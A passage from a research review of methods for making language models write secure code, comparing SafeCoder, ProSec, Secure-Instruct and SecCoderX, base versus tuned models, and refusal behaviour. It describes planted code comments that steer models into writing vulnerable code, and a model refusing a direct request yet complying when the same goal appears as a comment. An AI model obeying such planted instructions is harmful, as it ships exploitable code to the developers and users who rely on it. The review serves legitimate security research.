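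The lists for Python, C++ and Java pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Their similarity to a list calculated for working versus buggy code was much lower, at 0.02 to 0.44. This is some evidence that the models have a representation of security that does not depend on the programming language. The measurements show that secure and insecure code produce different internal activity, and the gains from using that difference are modest. They do not establish that the models are "often aware" of flaws in code they are writing, as Wendlinger and colleagues describe them.

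### Learned prompts and prefixes compared with LoRA

If secure methods are already in the model, changing its weights should have little advantage over steering it from outside. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2025) compared seven lightweight tuning methods on eight code models. One was LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's own weights. Another was prompt tuning, which is like a learned prefix but adds numbers only at the model's input, not at every layer.

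Every method except SVEN, which has its own training objective, trained its model to predict the next token in 140,668 Python snippets that had passed security checks. Lee and colleagues then gave each model 81 prompts covering 13 weaknesses, at six temperatures. Their main score is the share of programs that compile and that static analysis finds secure.

| | CodeGen2 16B | Average of eight models |
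|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 67.28% | 51.2% |
| LoRA | 74.49% | 56.3% |
| Learned prefix | 79.22% | 62.3% |
| Learned prompt | 80.86% | 64.8% |

Learned prompts and prefixes both scored higher than LoRA on every model, but the score reflects basic competence as well as security. On CodeGen2 16B, LoRA raised the share of programs that compiled from 87% to 96%, but the secure share of those programs stayed at about 78%. The learned prompt raised the secure share from 77% to 85%, so it improved security.

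The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's results for individual temperatures don't average to its totals. For CodeGen2 16B, the individual results average 62.3% without tuning, 62.3% with LoRA, 66.9% with a prefix and 71.4% with a prompt. Learned prompts still score highest, but LoRA's advantage over no tuning disappears. Lee and colleagues also didn't run functional tests on these programs, although the tuned models did slightly better on HumanEval.

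The method that changed the model least worked best, which fits the idea that security tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned. Learned prompts and prefixes cut injection weaknesses by about 92% but hardly reduced path traversal or hard-coded passwords, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the need to understand the surrounding program. However, He and Vechev's prefix had improved CodeGen on both of these weaknesses. The training examples may explain part of the difference, because He and Vechev used pairs that showed exactly what each fix changed, while Lee and colleagues used snippets that showed only secure code.

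## SafeCoder: ordinary instruction tuning compared with security tuning

He and Vechev designed SVEN for models that continue unfinished code, but most people now use models that follow instructions. In 2024 He and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning also makes a model's code more secure. The tuning helped only slightly, so they developed SafeCoder, which adds security examples to it. Their results are central to the argument that security has to be added after pretraining.

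### What ordinary instruction tuning changes

The SafeCoder paper first tested four instruction-tuned models from other developers. The share of the models' code that was secure ranged from 54.7% for Mistral-Instruct-7B to 63.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

To isolate the effect of ordinary instruction tuning, He and colleagues then tuned six base models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They trained the code models on 33,000 coding requests with answers, and the general-purpose models on 18,000 conversations between users and chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, the six models' code was secure 59% of the time before tuning and 65% after.

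The small gain is unsurprising given the loss that ordinary tuning minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{std}} = -\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, \mathbf{i})$$

Here $\mathbf{i}$ is the request and $o_t$ is token $t$ of the example answer. A token that sets the length of an encryption key has the same weight as a bracket. The model learns a secure habit only if the example answers show it, and few requests call for one. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only about 0.7% of a standard instruction-tuning set can trigger a known type of weakness. At that rate, 33,000 requests would include about 230 relevant ones, spread over many weaknesses and several languages.

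Results for individual scenarios changed greatly in both directions, which the averages don't show. For StarCoder-1B, the smallest of the six models, ordinary tuning raised the secure share by more than 10 percentage points in 19 of 60 scenarios and lowered it by more than 10 points in 8. In one scenario that loads YAML data in Python, the secure share rose from 35% to 100%. In a JavaScript scenario that generates a random number as a password, it fell from 93% to zero. Ordinary tuning changes the code a model tends to write, but nothing in the loss favours secure code.

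### How SafeCoder trains a model

Each of SafeCoder's security examples contains a request, a secure program $\mathbf{o}^{\text{sec}}$ and an insecure program $\mathbf{o}^{\text{vul}}$ that does the same job. As in SVEN, a mask $m_t$ limits the training to the tokens that differ between the two programs. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\text{sec}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}}, \mathbf{i})$$

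$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{\text{vul}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}}, \mathbf{i})\big)$$

The first loss falls as the secure tokens become more likely. The second, called an unlikelihood loss, falls as the insecure tokens become less likely.

In the paper's RSA example, the two programs are identical until `bits=`, which is followed by 2048 in the secure program and 1024 in the insecure one. Suppose each number is a single token and the model gives 1024 a probability of 0.6 and 2048 a probability of 0.3. Then $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}$ is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ and the unlikelihood loss, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}$, is $-\log(1 - 0.6) = 0.92$, for a total of 2.12. If training changes the probabilities to 0.02 for 1024 and 0.95 for 2048, the total falls to 0.07. The unlikelihood loss alone would not be enough, because the model could also reduce it by switching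 to 512 bits. But it adds a large penalty when the insecure token is very likely, rising from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 4.61 at 0.99.

In the invented password example, pretraining led to a probability $q$ of 0.7 for `md5`. If a security example marks `scrypt` as secure and `md5` as insecure, both losses equal $-\log(1-q)$, so their sum is smallest at $q = 0$, however common `md5` is.

He and colleagues tested how much each part contributes. Without the unlikelihood loss, the secure share fell from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2, a general-purpose model. Without the masks, it fell to about 80% for both.

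SafeCoder mixes the security examples with the ordinary ones and applies the corresponding loss to each, so the model keeps training on general tasks while it learns to make secure choices. He and colleagues also adapted SVEN to instruction tuning and varied how strongly it kept the model's predictions close to its earlier ones. In those tests, improving either the security or the functional correctness of the code made the other worse.

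To find security examples, the team started with 145 million code changes on GitHub and used keywords to select about 150,000 that might fix a vulnerability. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 fixes, which the team cut to 465 to balance and clean the set. GPT-4 wrote a request for each fix, with instructions not to mention security. Together with SVEN's 803 pairs, this made 1,268 examples covering 25 weaknesses in six languages. Some combinations of weakness and language had only one example, so the team repeated examples until each combination had at least 20, or 40 for the general-purpose models.

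### Results on six models

The test had 60 scenarios, including the 18 from SVEN's main test. Each model wrote 100 programs per scenario, and CodeQL checked those that compiled. The table also gives HumanEval scores for a single attempt.

| Model | Secure: base | Secure: ordinary tuning | Secure: SafeCoder | HumanEval: base | HumanEval: ordinary tuning | HumanEval: SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
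| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 14.9% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 21.2% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Adding SafeCoder's security examples to ordinary instruction tuning raised the share of generated code that was secure by 21 to 30 percentage points. The comparison is well controlled because both versions of each model trained on the same ordinary instruction-tuning data.

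He and colleagues describe the improvement as "security-for-free", which is nearly right for general ability. Compared with ordinary tuning, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.5 points, and scores on a second set of Python problems were about level on average. But all six models did slightly worse on HumanEval, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. If the security examples had no effect, all six scores would fall about once in 64 times, so the examples probably lowered performance slightly.

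### How narrow the new habits are

SafeCoder did little for weaknesses outside its training data. On 15 scenarios covering ten such weaknesses, the share of generated code that was secure averaged 57.9% across four models after ordinary tuning and 59.5% with SafeCoder. Mistral-7B gained almost 10 points, but StarCoder-1B lost 4. SVEN's prefix had also helped less with most weaknesses absent from its training data.

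The new habits could fail to carry over from one programming language to another. In Python, the share of StarCoder-1B's RSA keys that were long enough rose from 83% after ordinary tuning to 100% with SafeCoder. In Go it fell from 54% to 24%, and in Java it stayed at zero. The training data included three Go examples and one Java example of this weakness, inadequate encryption strength. A model that had learned that RSA keys need at least 2048 bits should have improved in all three languages. StarCoder-1B seems to have learned something closer to which number to write in a particular kind of Python call.

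Training on security examples sometimes made code less secure. On a task to hash a password in Python, StarCoder-1B's code was secure 97% of the time after ordinary tuning but only 3% of the time with SafeCoder. A version trained on SVEN's pairs without the 465 new examples scored 93%, so the new examples probably caused the drop. They included 23 Python fixes for weak cryptography. One possible explanation is that some of these replaced a broken hash with a fast modern one, which is fine for many purposes but not for passwords.

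In other scenarios, security tuning may have taught StarCoder-1B new methods rather than only bringing out what it already knew. The base model wrote no secure programs in 12 of the 60 scenarios, such as making a secure web request in Go. SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to about 99% or more in 11 of these and to 81% in the other.

But the team sampled at temperature 0.4, which makes rare choices much rarer. If a program's security depends on a single choice and the model gives the secure option a probability of 10%, sampling at this temperature lowers the odds from $1/9$ to $(1/9)^{1/0.4} = 1/243$, a probability of about 0.4%. A hundred samples would then contain no secure program about two-thirds of the time. So a model could score zero even if pretraining had taught it something about the secure method.

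### Secure-Instruct and examples written by larger models

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, avoided the shortage of real fixes by having larger models write the examples. They prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with MITRE's descriptions of 44 weaknesses and asked for secure programs in several languages. They then screened the programs with the static analysers CodeQL and SonarQube, which left 15,600 examples at a cost of about $224.

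They compared the resulting models with the base models and with the SafeCoder versions that He and colleagues had released. They tested the models on their own benchmark, CWEBench, which has 93 scenarios covering 44 weaknesses and checks the code with CodeQL, and on CWEval, which runs the programs.

| | CodeLlama-7B: secure on CWEBench | CodeLlama-7B: works and secure on CWEval | Mistral-7B: secure on CWEBench | Mistral-7B: works and secure on CWEval |
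|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.6% | 8.9% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 60.4% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct | 69.8% | 22.9% | 66.4% | 18.3% |

SafeCoder's gain was much smaller on the wider CodeQL test than on its own 60 scenarios, and Secure-Instruct did better, but Li and colleagues did not include a model with only ordinary instruction tuning. In He and colleagues' experiment, ordinary tuning alone raised the share of CodeLlama-7B's code that was secure by almost 10 points, so it could account for part of the rise from 47.6% to 69.8%. The share of HumanEval problems that CodeLlama-7B solved also rose from 25.5% to 35.6% after Secure-Instruct, so some of the model's gain on CWEval comes from being better at programming in general.

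The number of examples mattered more than including insecure ones. Li and colleagues also made 856 pairs of insecure and secure programs and trained on them with SafeCoder's losses. Training on a similar number of secure programs alone worked about as well across four models. Using all 15,600 secure programs raised the share of secure code by another 1 to 8 percentage points. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that the unlikelihood loss helped considerably, though their training data and tests were also different.

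These results are weaker evidence of latent ability than SVEN's. Each model was trained on thousands of secure programs written by much larger models, so it may well have learned methods it had not learned in pretraining.

### ProSec and a model's own mistakes

ProSec, a method by Xu and colleagues, starts with an instruction-tuned model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model, writes requests that are likely to lead to a particular weakness. The model being trained answers each request several times, and a static analyser picks out the insecure answers. The same model then tries to repair its insecure code using a description of the flaw, and the analyser keeps the repairs that pass.

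Each pair consists of a repaired program $y_w$ and an insecure program $y_l$. Training makes the repaired one more likely than the insecure one by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $x$ is the request and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by the length of each program stops the loss from favouring short ones. The constant $\gamma$ sets how large a lead the repaired program should have, and $\beta$ scales the difference.

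On 694 test requests, ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable code written by CodeLlama-7B-Instruct from 52.04% to 26.04%. Training the same model on SafeCoder's data with this loss reduced the share only to 40.33%. ProSec also raised the model's scores on two tests of ordinary programming by about 4 and 5 points.

ProSec is good evidence of latent ability because both programs in each pair come from the model itself, so it must already have been able to write the secure one once someone pointed out the flaw. But Xu and colleagues did not test base models, so that ability could have come from instruction tuning as well as from pretraining.

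The team also had to stop the model from applying security measures everywhere, such as cleaning text that a program only prints to a terminal. They added pairs based on ordinary requests, in which the normal answer is preferred to the repaired program. In a run that kept only a tenth of these pairs, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, the lowest of any model compared, but the model solved only 15% of the ordinary programming tasks, down from 42.8% before the training.

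### When the secure code stops working

Measurements like this support the main criticism of security tuning. Santos de Moura and colleagues write that methods for secure code "often trade functionality for security". They cite Dai and colleagues, who found that SVEN often left out risky code.

Dai and colleagues applied SafeCoder to the same five open models and tested them on the same 1,140 Python tasks. Depending on the model, 21% to 84% of the programs that had been secure and working no longer worked afterwards. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, SafeCoder turned 20 working but insecure programs into ones that passed the security scanners but did not work. In 12 of the 20 it had removed the risky code, and 5 still contained a flaw that the scanners missed.

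In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) found similar losses with both SafeCoder and ProSec. They scored each program from 0 to 1 by how well it worked, but gave insecure programs 0. The averages over two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval, are below. SecCoderX is their own method.

| Starting model | Before security tuning | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
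|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.96% | 17.15% | 11.60% | 21.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.44% | 19.49% | 13.08% | 31.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.45% | 20.15% | 20.53% | 35.82% |

Wu and colleagues call the starting models "base", but all three had already been instruction-tuned. SafeCoder combines security training with ordinary instruction tuning, so it instruction-tuned them again. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's score from 26% to 35% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 80% to 62%. Its ordinary examples date from 2023, and they probably improved CodeLlama, the weaker model, but undid some of the better training that the newer Qwen model had received. Part of Qwen's loss may therefore come from these examples rather than the security training.

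That defence doesn't explain why the average functional score of CodeLlama-7B's programs on CyberSecEval fell from 36% to 26% even as the model improved on general problems. The drop in functionality seems to be worst on tasks that involve security, which general benchmarks like HumanEval hardly cover. He et al. and Xu et al. measured security and functionality on separate tasks, so they would have missed it.

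Another criticism is that the tuning may teach a model to satisfy one detector. Jingxuan He and colleagues used CodeQL both to confirm the fixes in their training data and to grade the models. Xu and colleagues also used one analyser for both selecting training data and measuring security. When Dai and colleagues ran three scanners on the code that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote after SafeCoder training, CodeQL rated 98.8% of it secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. In a small manual check of programs that Mistral-7B wrote with SVEN, CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 flawed programs.

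CodeQL also rated nearly 100% of the code from models without any security training as secure, so these figures mostly show that it is a poor measure of security on those tasks. It can be much more accurate on scenarios that its rules cover. Li and colleagues checked 291 programs from CWEBench that CodeQL had rated secure and agreed with every rating. Because CodeQL misses vulnerabilities on some tasks, some researchers now use a second scanner as well. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, for example, added a benchmark that uses both CodeQL and SonarQube.

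Li and colleagues tested SafeCoder on CWEval, which runs the generated programs instead of relying on a scanner. CodeLlama-7B passed the security tests 17.8% of the time as a base model and 17.4% with SafeCoder, although SafeCoder had produced a 13-point gain on CWEBench when measured with CodeQL. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so overfitting to CodeQL may explain only part of the difference.

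### Reinforcement learning

SecCoderX tries to improve security without encouraging the model to delete code. It uses reinforcement learning, and the model writes several programs for each request. Wu and colleagues first trained a separate model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a program contains a given weakness. They then score each program with

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

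The format reward $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly. The security reward $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. The other two rewards compare the new program with the one the model wrote for the same request before this training. The length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, and drops to −2 if its length is far outside that range. The reward $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures from 0 to 1 how similar the two programs are in structure.

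If the original program is insecure and the model repeats it, the score is $1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2$. A secure version of similar length with a structural similarity of 0.8 scores $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 \times 1 \times 1.8 = 7.6$. An empty function is also secure, but with a similarity of 0 it scores $1 + 2 - 2 + 2 \times (-2) \times 1 = -3$, which is lower than the score for repeating the insecure original.

SecCoderX was the only one of the three methods to improve the combined score for every model, but only by 2.0 to 3.5 points. On CWEval, the benchmark that runs the programs, the score fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama-7B and rose by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With 119 tasks and one program for each, such differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the average gain came from CyberSecEval, where another language model judged how well the programs worked. When the model that provided the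 security reward was tested on four sets of labelled code, about 41% of the programs it flagged as vulnerable were secure.

Wu and colleagues conclude that secure coding knowledge is "already latent" in the models. The training method supports this, because the model receives scores for its own programs but no secure examples, so training can only reinforce methods it already uses at least occasionally. But the gains were small, which suggests either that these models had little more of this knowledge to bring out or that the reward was too unreliable to do so.

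### Whether later tuning is necessary

He and colleagues chose instruction tuning because it takes far less computation and far fewer examples than pretraining a model from scratch. This is a strong argument. Their 1,268 security examples changed the behaviour of models trained on enormous amounts of code, and the examples for Secure-Instruct cost less than many software licences. A developer who already has a finished model cannot realistically change its pretraining.

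The results show that the six base models needed something more than pretraining and ordinary tuning to write secure code reliably, but not that it had to be security tuning. Fu and colleagues made a base model's code more secure by restricting which phrases it could write, without changing its parameters. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that giving six models guidance about the risks of a particular task raised the share of CWEval tasks for which they wrote secure, working code. Filtering insecure code out of the pretraining data might also work, but nobody has compared it with later tuning on the same model.

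The best stage for adding security is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues argue that security tuning works better after instruction tuning, as in ProSec, than during it, as in SafeCoder, because CodeLlama-7B wrote vulnerable code 26.04% of the time with ProSec and 42.88% with SafeCoder. But ProSec also used more data, and different data. When they used SafeCoder's data in the later stage, the rate was 40.33%, so most of the difference came from the data.

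Later tuning is therefore best seen as the least laborious tested way to change how a finished model writes code, but it has not been shown to be necessary. The labor it takes depends on how well the tuning carries over to weaknesses and languages outside its examples. If each weakness needs its own examples in each language, as the RSA results suggest, covering all the mistakes that programmers make could take far more than 1,268 examples.

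## Base models and their instruction-tuned versions compared in 2026

When He et al. applied ordinary instruction tuning to base models, the share of the models' code that was secure rose only from 59% to 65%. Developers publish many open models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so researchers can also test the effects of the developers' own tuning. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) compared both kinds of model on ordinary programming tasks and on tasks where a comment in the file contained a request for something insecure.

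### Ordinary tasks and insecure instructions

The study covered four base models and six instruction-tuned ones, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program for each of 700 ordinary Python tasks and completed 700 small web applications built with Flask, a Python library. In each application, a visitor's input could reach a sensitive operation such as a database query, and a comment described an insecure way to finish the code.

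The comment represents text that an attacker planted in a forum answer or shared project and a developer then copied. A model processes the whole file as one stream of text, with no reliable way to identify who wrote each line. However, the test made models especially likely to follow the comment, because the user's prompt asked them to complete the parts that such comments marked.

Munir and colleagues checked the programs with five detectors: a tool that traces user input through a program, a set of hand-written patterns, a search for exposed secrets, a small language model, and Bandit. They counted a program as vulnerable if any of the five reported a weakness of at least medium severity.

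On the ordinary tasks, between 1.7% and 5.1% of each model's programs were vulnerable. The base models averaged 4.3% and the tuned models 3.3%. When the file contained the insecure instruction, the rates ranged from 77.4% to 92.3%, averaging 86.5% for base models and 84.5% for tuned ones.

A model therefore doesn't need instruction tuning to follow a comment. In public code, a comment that describes a step usually comes just before code that carries it out, so a model that predicts the next token well will write that code, whether or not the step is safe. Copilot similarly repeated an insecure query that was already in the file.

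### Three pairs of siblings

The base and tuned averages cover different sets of models, so a difference between them could come from the choice of models. With the insecure instruction, StarCoderBase had the lowest rate of all, at 77.4%, which lowers the base average, but the study did not include its tuned version. CodeLlama-13B, at 77.6%, lowers the tuned average, and the study did not include its base version.

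The study included both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The two versions in each pair share the same pretraining, design and size, so a difference between them is much better evidence about tuning than a difference between unrelated models.

| Pair | Ordinary tasks: base | Ordinary tasks: tuned | Insecure instruction: base | Insecure instruction: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
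| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 4.7% | 3.0% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 4.6% | 3.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro (3B) | 4.4% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 84.1% |

The instruction-tuned version had a lower vulnerability rate than its base model in every comparison. With the insecure instruction, the rates were lower by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points, an average of 4.8, more than twice the 2.0-point difference between the group averages. On the ordinary tasks, the three base models wrote 96 vulnerable programs out of 2,100 and their tuned versions wrote 58. This is a fairly large relative improvement, but when each pair is considered separately, only Granite's is clearly too large to be chance.

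Some of the improvement may come from the format of the test. The tuned models received each task in their usual chat format, while the base models received plain text with headings. A base model is also less likely to stop when it has finished the task, and any extra code it writes before the 500-token limit gives the detectors more to flag.

### What the confidence interval allows

Munir and colleagues wanted to show that base and tuned models follow insecure instructions about equally often. They chose a margin of 10 percentage points and tested whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lay entirely within it. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a study of ten models could easily miss a real difference.

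The interval runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points, where a positive number means base models wrote vulnerable code more often. It fits within the 10-point margin but not a stricter 5-point margin. The data are therefore good evidence against a gap of more than 10 points in either direction between groups of models like these. They are compatible with tuning that lowers the rate of vulnerable code by 9 points, raises it by 5, or has no effect.

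The intervals for the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs also fit within the 10-point margin. Granite's runs from 5.3 to 11.0 points, so its tuned version almost certainly wrote vulnerable code less often than its base model on these tasks, possibly by more than the margin. The group averages can fairly be called "equivalent" at that margin, but this does not mean that tuning had no effect. The effect was small compared with the vulnerability that remained, since even Granite's tuned version wrote vulnerable code 84% of the time.

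These intervals are weak evidence about other models. The pairs cover only three tuning methods, and a developer who trained specifically against planted instructions might get a very different result. Munir and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability, but their largest model had only 13 billion parameters. They tested no closed models, which have generally received the most safety training, and used only one programming language and one web library.

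### Why the ordinary rates are so low

The rate of about 4% on ordinary tasks in the 2026 study can be consistent with the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot, because they chose scenarios that invite mistakes, while most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to make one. If one task in ten involved a password, a database or something similar, and a model got 40% of those wrong and none of the rest, its overall rate would be 4%, even though its code for those tasks was no more secure than Copilot's.

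The detectors may also have missed some flaws. The five combined catch more than any one alone, and Bandit by itself flagged only 21% of the programs that the full set flagged in the test with insecure instructions. But the hand-written patterns partly matched the web weaknesses in the other set of tasks, and nobody labelled the programs by hand to measure what the detectors missed.

Vulnerable code was about 20 times as common with the insecure instruction, partly because the tasks were different. Munir and colleagues used the instruction only in web applications where a mistake was easy to make, and they did not test those applications without it. They acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effects of the instruction and the tasks. If the models would have written vulnerable code in 40% of those applications anyway, the instruction roughly doubled the rate. The measured rates also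 depend on the detectors. Without the hand-written patterns, the rates with the instruction fall to between about 62% and 79% for eight models and between 46% and 54% for the other two. These problems matter less for comparisons within sibling pairs, because both models in a pair faced the same tasks and detectors.

### Why a base model has no trained tendency to refuse

The tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5 never declined to follow the insecure comments in a smaller check, which used 30 of the tasks and put the comment in three different positions. Developers usually train refusal separately from secure coding.

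Given a request for a harmful program, a base model might produce the program, an argument between forum users or a refusal, with probabilities learned from its training data. Safety tuning makes refusals more likely by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) notes that models are unlikely to refuse technical requests directly without such training.

The content of the tuning data matters more than whether a model was tuned at all. In *Code Red!* (2025), Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues gave harmful programming requests to 70 chat models. Versions that other developers had tuned further on data without refusals usually complied more often than the chat models they started from. In a more general test, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful queries, although its developer had instruction-tuned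 it.

### Base models that refuse anyway

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) compared three base models with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests of many kinds. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. The prompts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, which probably explains much of the base models' refusal rate, because assistants in the training data often turn down harmful requests.

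In the discussion below the post, a test of Pythia 12B, an older base model, supports that explanation. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite. Many of these refusals were claims not to understand the request or not to know how to fulfil it.

Some base models may also have learned refusals from chatbot text in their pretraining data. ChatGPT's output has spread across the web since late 2022, and commenters pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. A base model trained on such data has already had something like instruction tuning, which could also narrow the gap between base and instruction-tuned versions in studies of secure code. But LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data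 predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests too, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful queries. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, used 60 harmful prompts to test OLMo 2 1B at five stages of training. The base version rarely refused, while all four later versions refused nearly all of them.

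With refusals, as with secure code, tuning seems partly to strengthen what pretraining has already taught. *Base LLMs refuse too* describes steering base models using the average difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless requests, much like the method Wendlinger and colleagues later used for secure code. With this steering, the models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests.

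Developers can also teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages, including pages about malware and hacking, into conversations in which an assistant declines to help. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, and the share of unsafe completions from its base models fell from 9.9% to 1.0%, though neither figure is specific to code.

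### No direct comparison on harmful code

No published study appears to compare base models with their own tuned versions on requests for harmful code. The general tests include some such requests but don't report them separately. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that 129 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the collection Labunets drew on, ask for code. It also reviews 13 sets of requests for malicious code, and the developers of those sets tested mostly tuned models.

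General refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model will respond to requests for harmful code. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test, in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but refused matching requests for working code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Refusal can also differ within one family of tuned models. *Willing but Unable* (2026) found that a model with 14 billion parameters refused every request to make code insecure, while smaller versions often complied.

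One study did include a base model, and its results show that refusal rates can be misleading. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent 320 direct requests for malicious code to 12 models. They counted CodeGen-Multi, a base model with 350 million parameters, as refusing 66% of the requests, while the tuned Llama-3.3-70B refused only 25%.

CodeGen probably failed to answer much more often than it declined to. Its answers that didn't count as refusals averaged about 1.5 on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (complete, harmful code), while Llama's averaged almost 4. Other language models judged what counted as a refusal, and they disagreed widely about CodeGen. On disguised versions of the requests, three judges put its refusal rate at 40%, 43% and 81%, but they put the rate for OpenAI's o1-preview at 76% to 79%. A fair comparison of a base model and its tuned version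 would therefore have to count both how often each one refused and how often it wrote harmful code that worked.

A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions would have to vary the form of the request. On average, the models in *RMCBench* (2024) refused 40% of plain-language requests for malicious code, but only 12% of requests that included code to complete or translate. In a July 2026 example from Munir and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to write an insecure function but wrote it when the same goal appeared as a comment in unfinished code.

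## What asking a model for secure code achieves

Munir and colleagues found that a comment asking for insecure code usually produces it. If a request for secure code worked as well, the high vulnerability rates in earlier experiments might only reflect the lack of such a request. Adding "in a secure manner" to one prompt in the Copilot audit showed no sign of helping. Later studies tested such requests on many more tasks and found effects ranging from almost none to very large. These later studies all used instruction-tuned models, so they show what a finished model can do and only indirectly what it learned in pretraining.

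### A security instruction tested with formal proofs

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux asked models for programs in which security mistakes are easy to make. They checked the results partly by formal verification with Z3, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of mathematical conditions and, if so, gives an example.

Suppose a C function requests memory for $n$ integers of 4 bytes each, and the computer stores the total as a 32-bit number. Totals of $2^{32}$ or more wrap round and start again from zero. The tool asks Z3 whether any $n$ satisfies

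$$4n \bmod 2^{32} < n$$

One solution is $n = 2^{30} + 1$. The total is then $2^{32} + 4$, which wraps round to 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and may then write more than a billion. A line that rejects very large values of $n$ would prevent this.

Such a proof is stronger evidence than a match with a suspicious pattern, but it depends on its assumptions. A 64-bit computer normally does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the same $n$ would cause no overflow. The tool had a proof for only 90 of the 162 programs it flagged in the first round of the instruction test.

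In one test, five models answered the same 50 prompts twice, the second time with an added instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. In a separate test, each model reviewed those of its own programs that Z3 had proved vulnerable.

| Model | Vulnerable, no instruction | Vulnerable, with instruction | Own flawed programs detected in review |
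|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| All | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 |

The instruction reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 162 to 152 out of 250. Blain and Noiseux call this improvement "noise" and conclude that security instructions are insufficient. But the sample is too small to rule out a useful effect. If the two sets of programs are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a reduction of 12 percentage points to an increase of 4. More strikingly, the vulnerability rate for memory allocation was essentially unchanged, even though the instruction specifically mentioned overflow.

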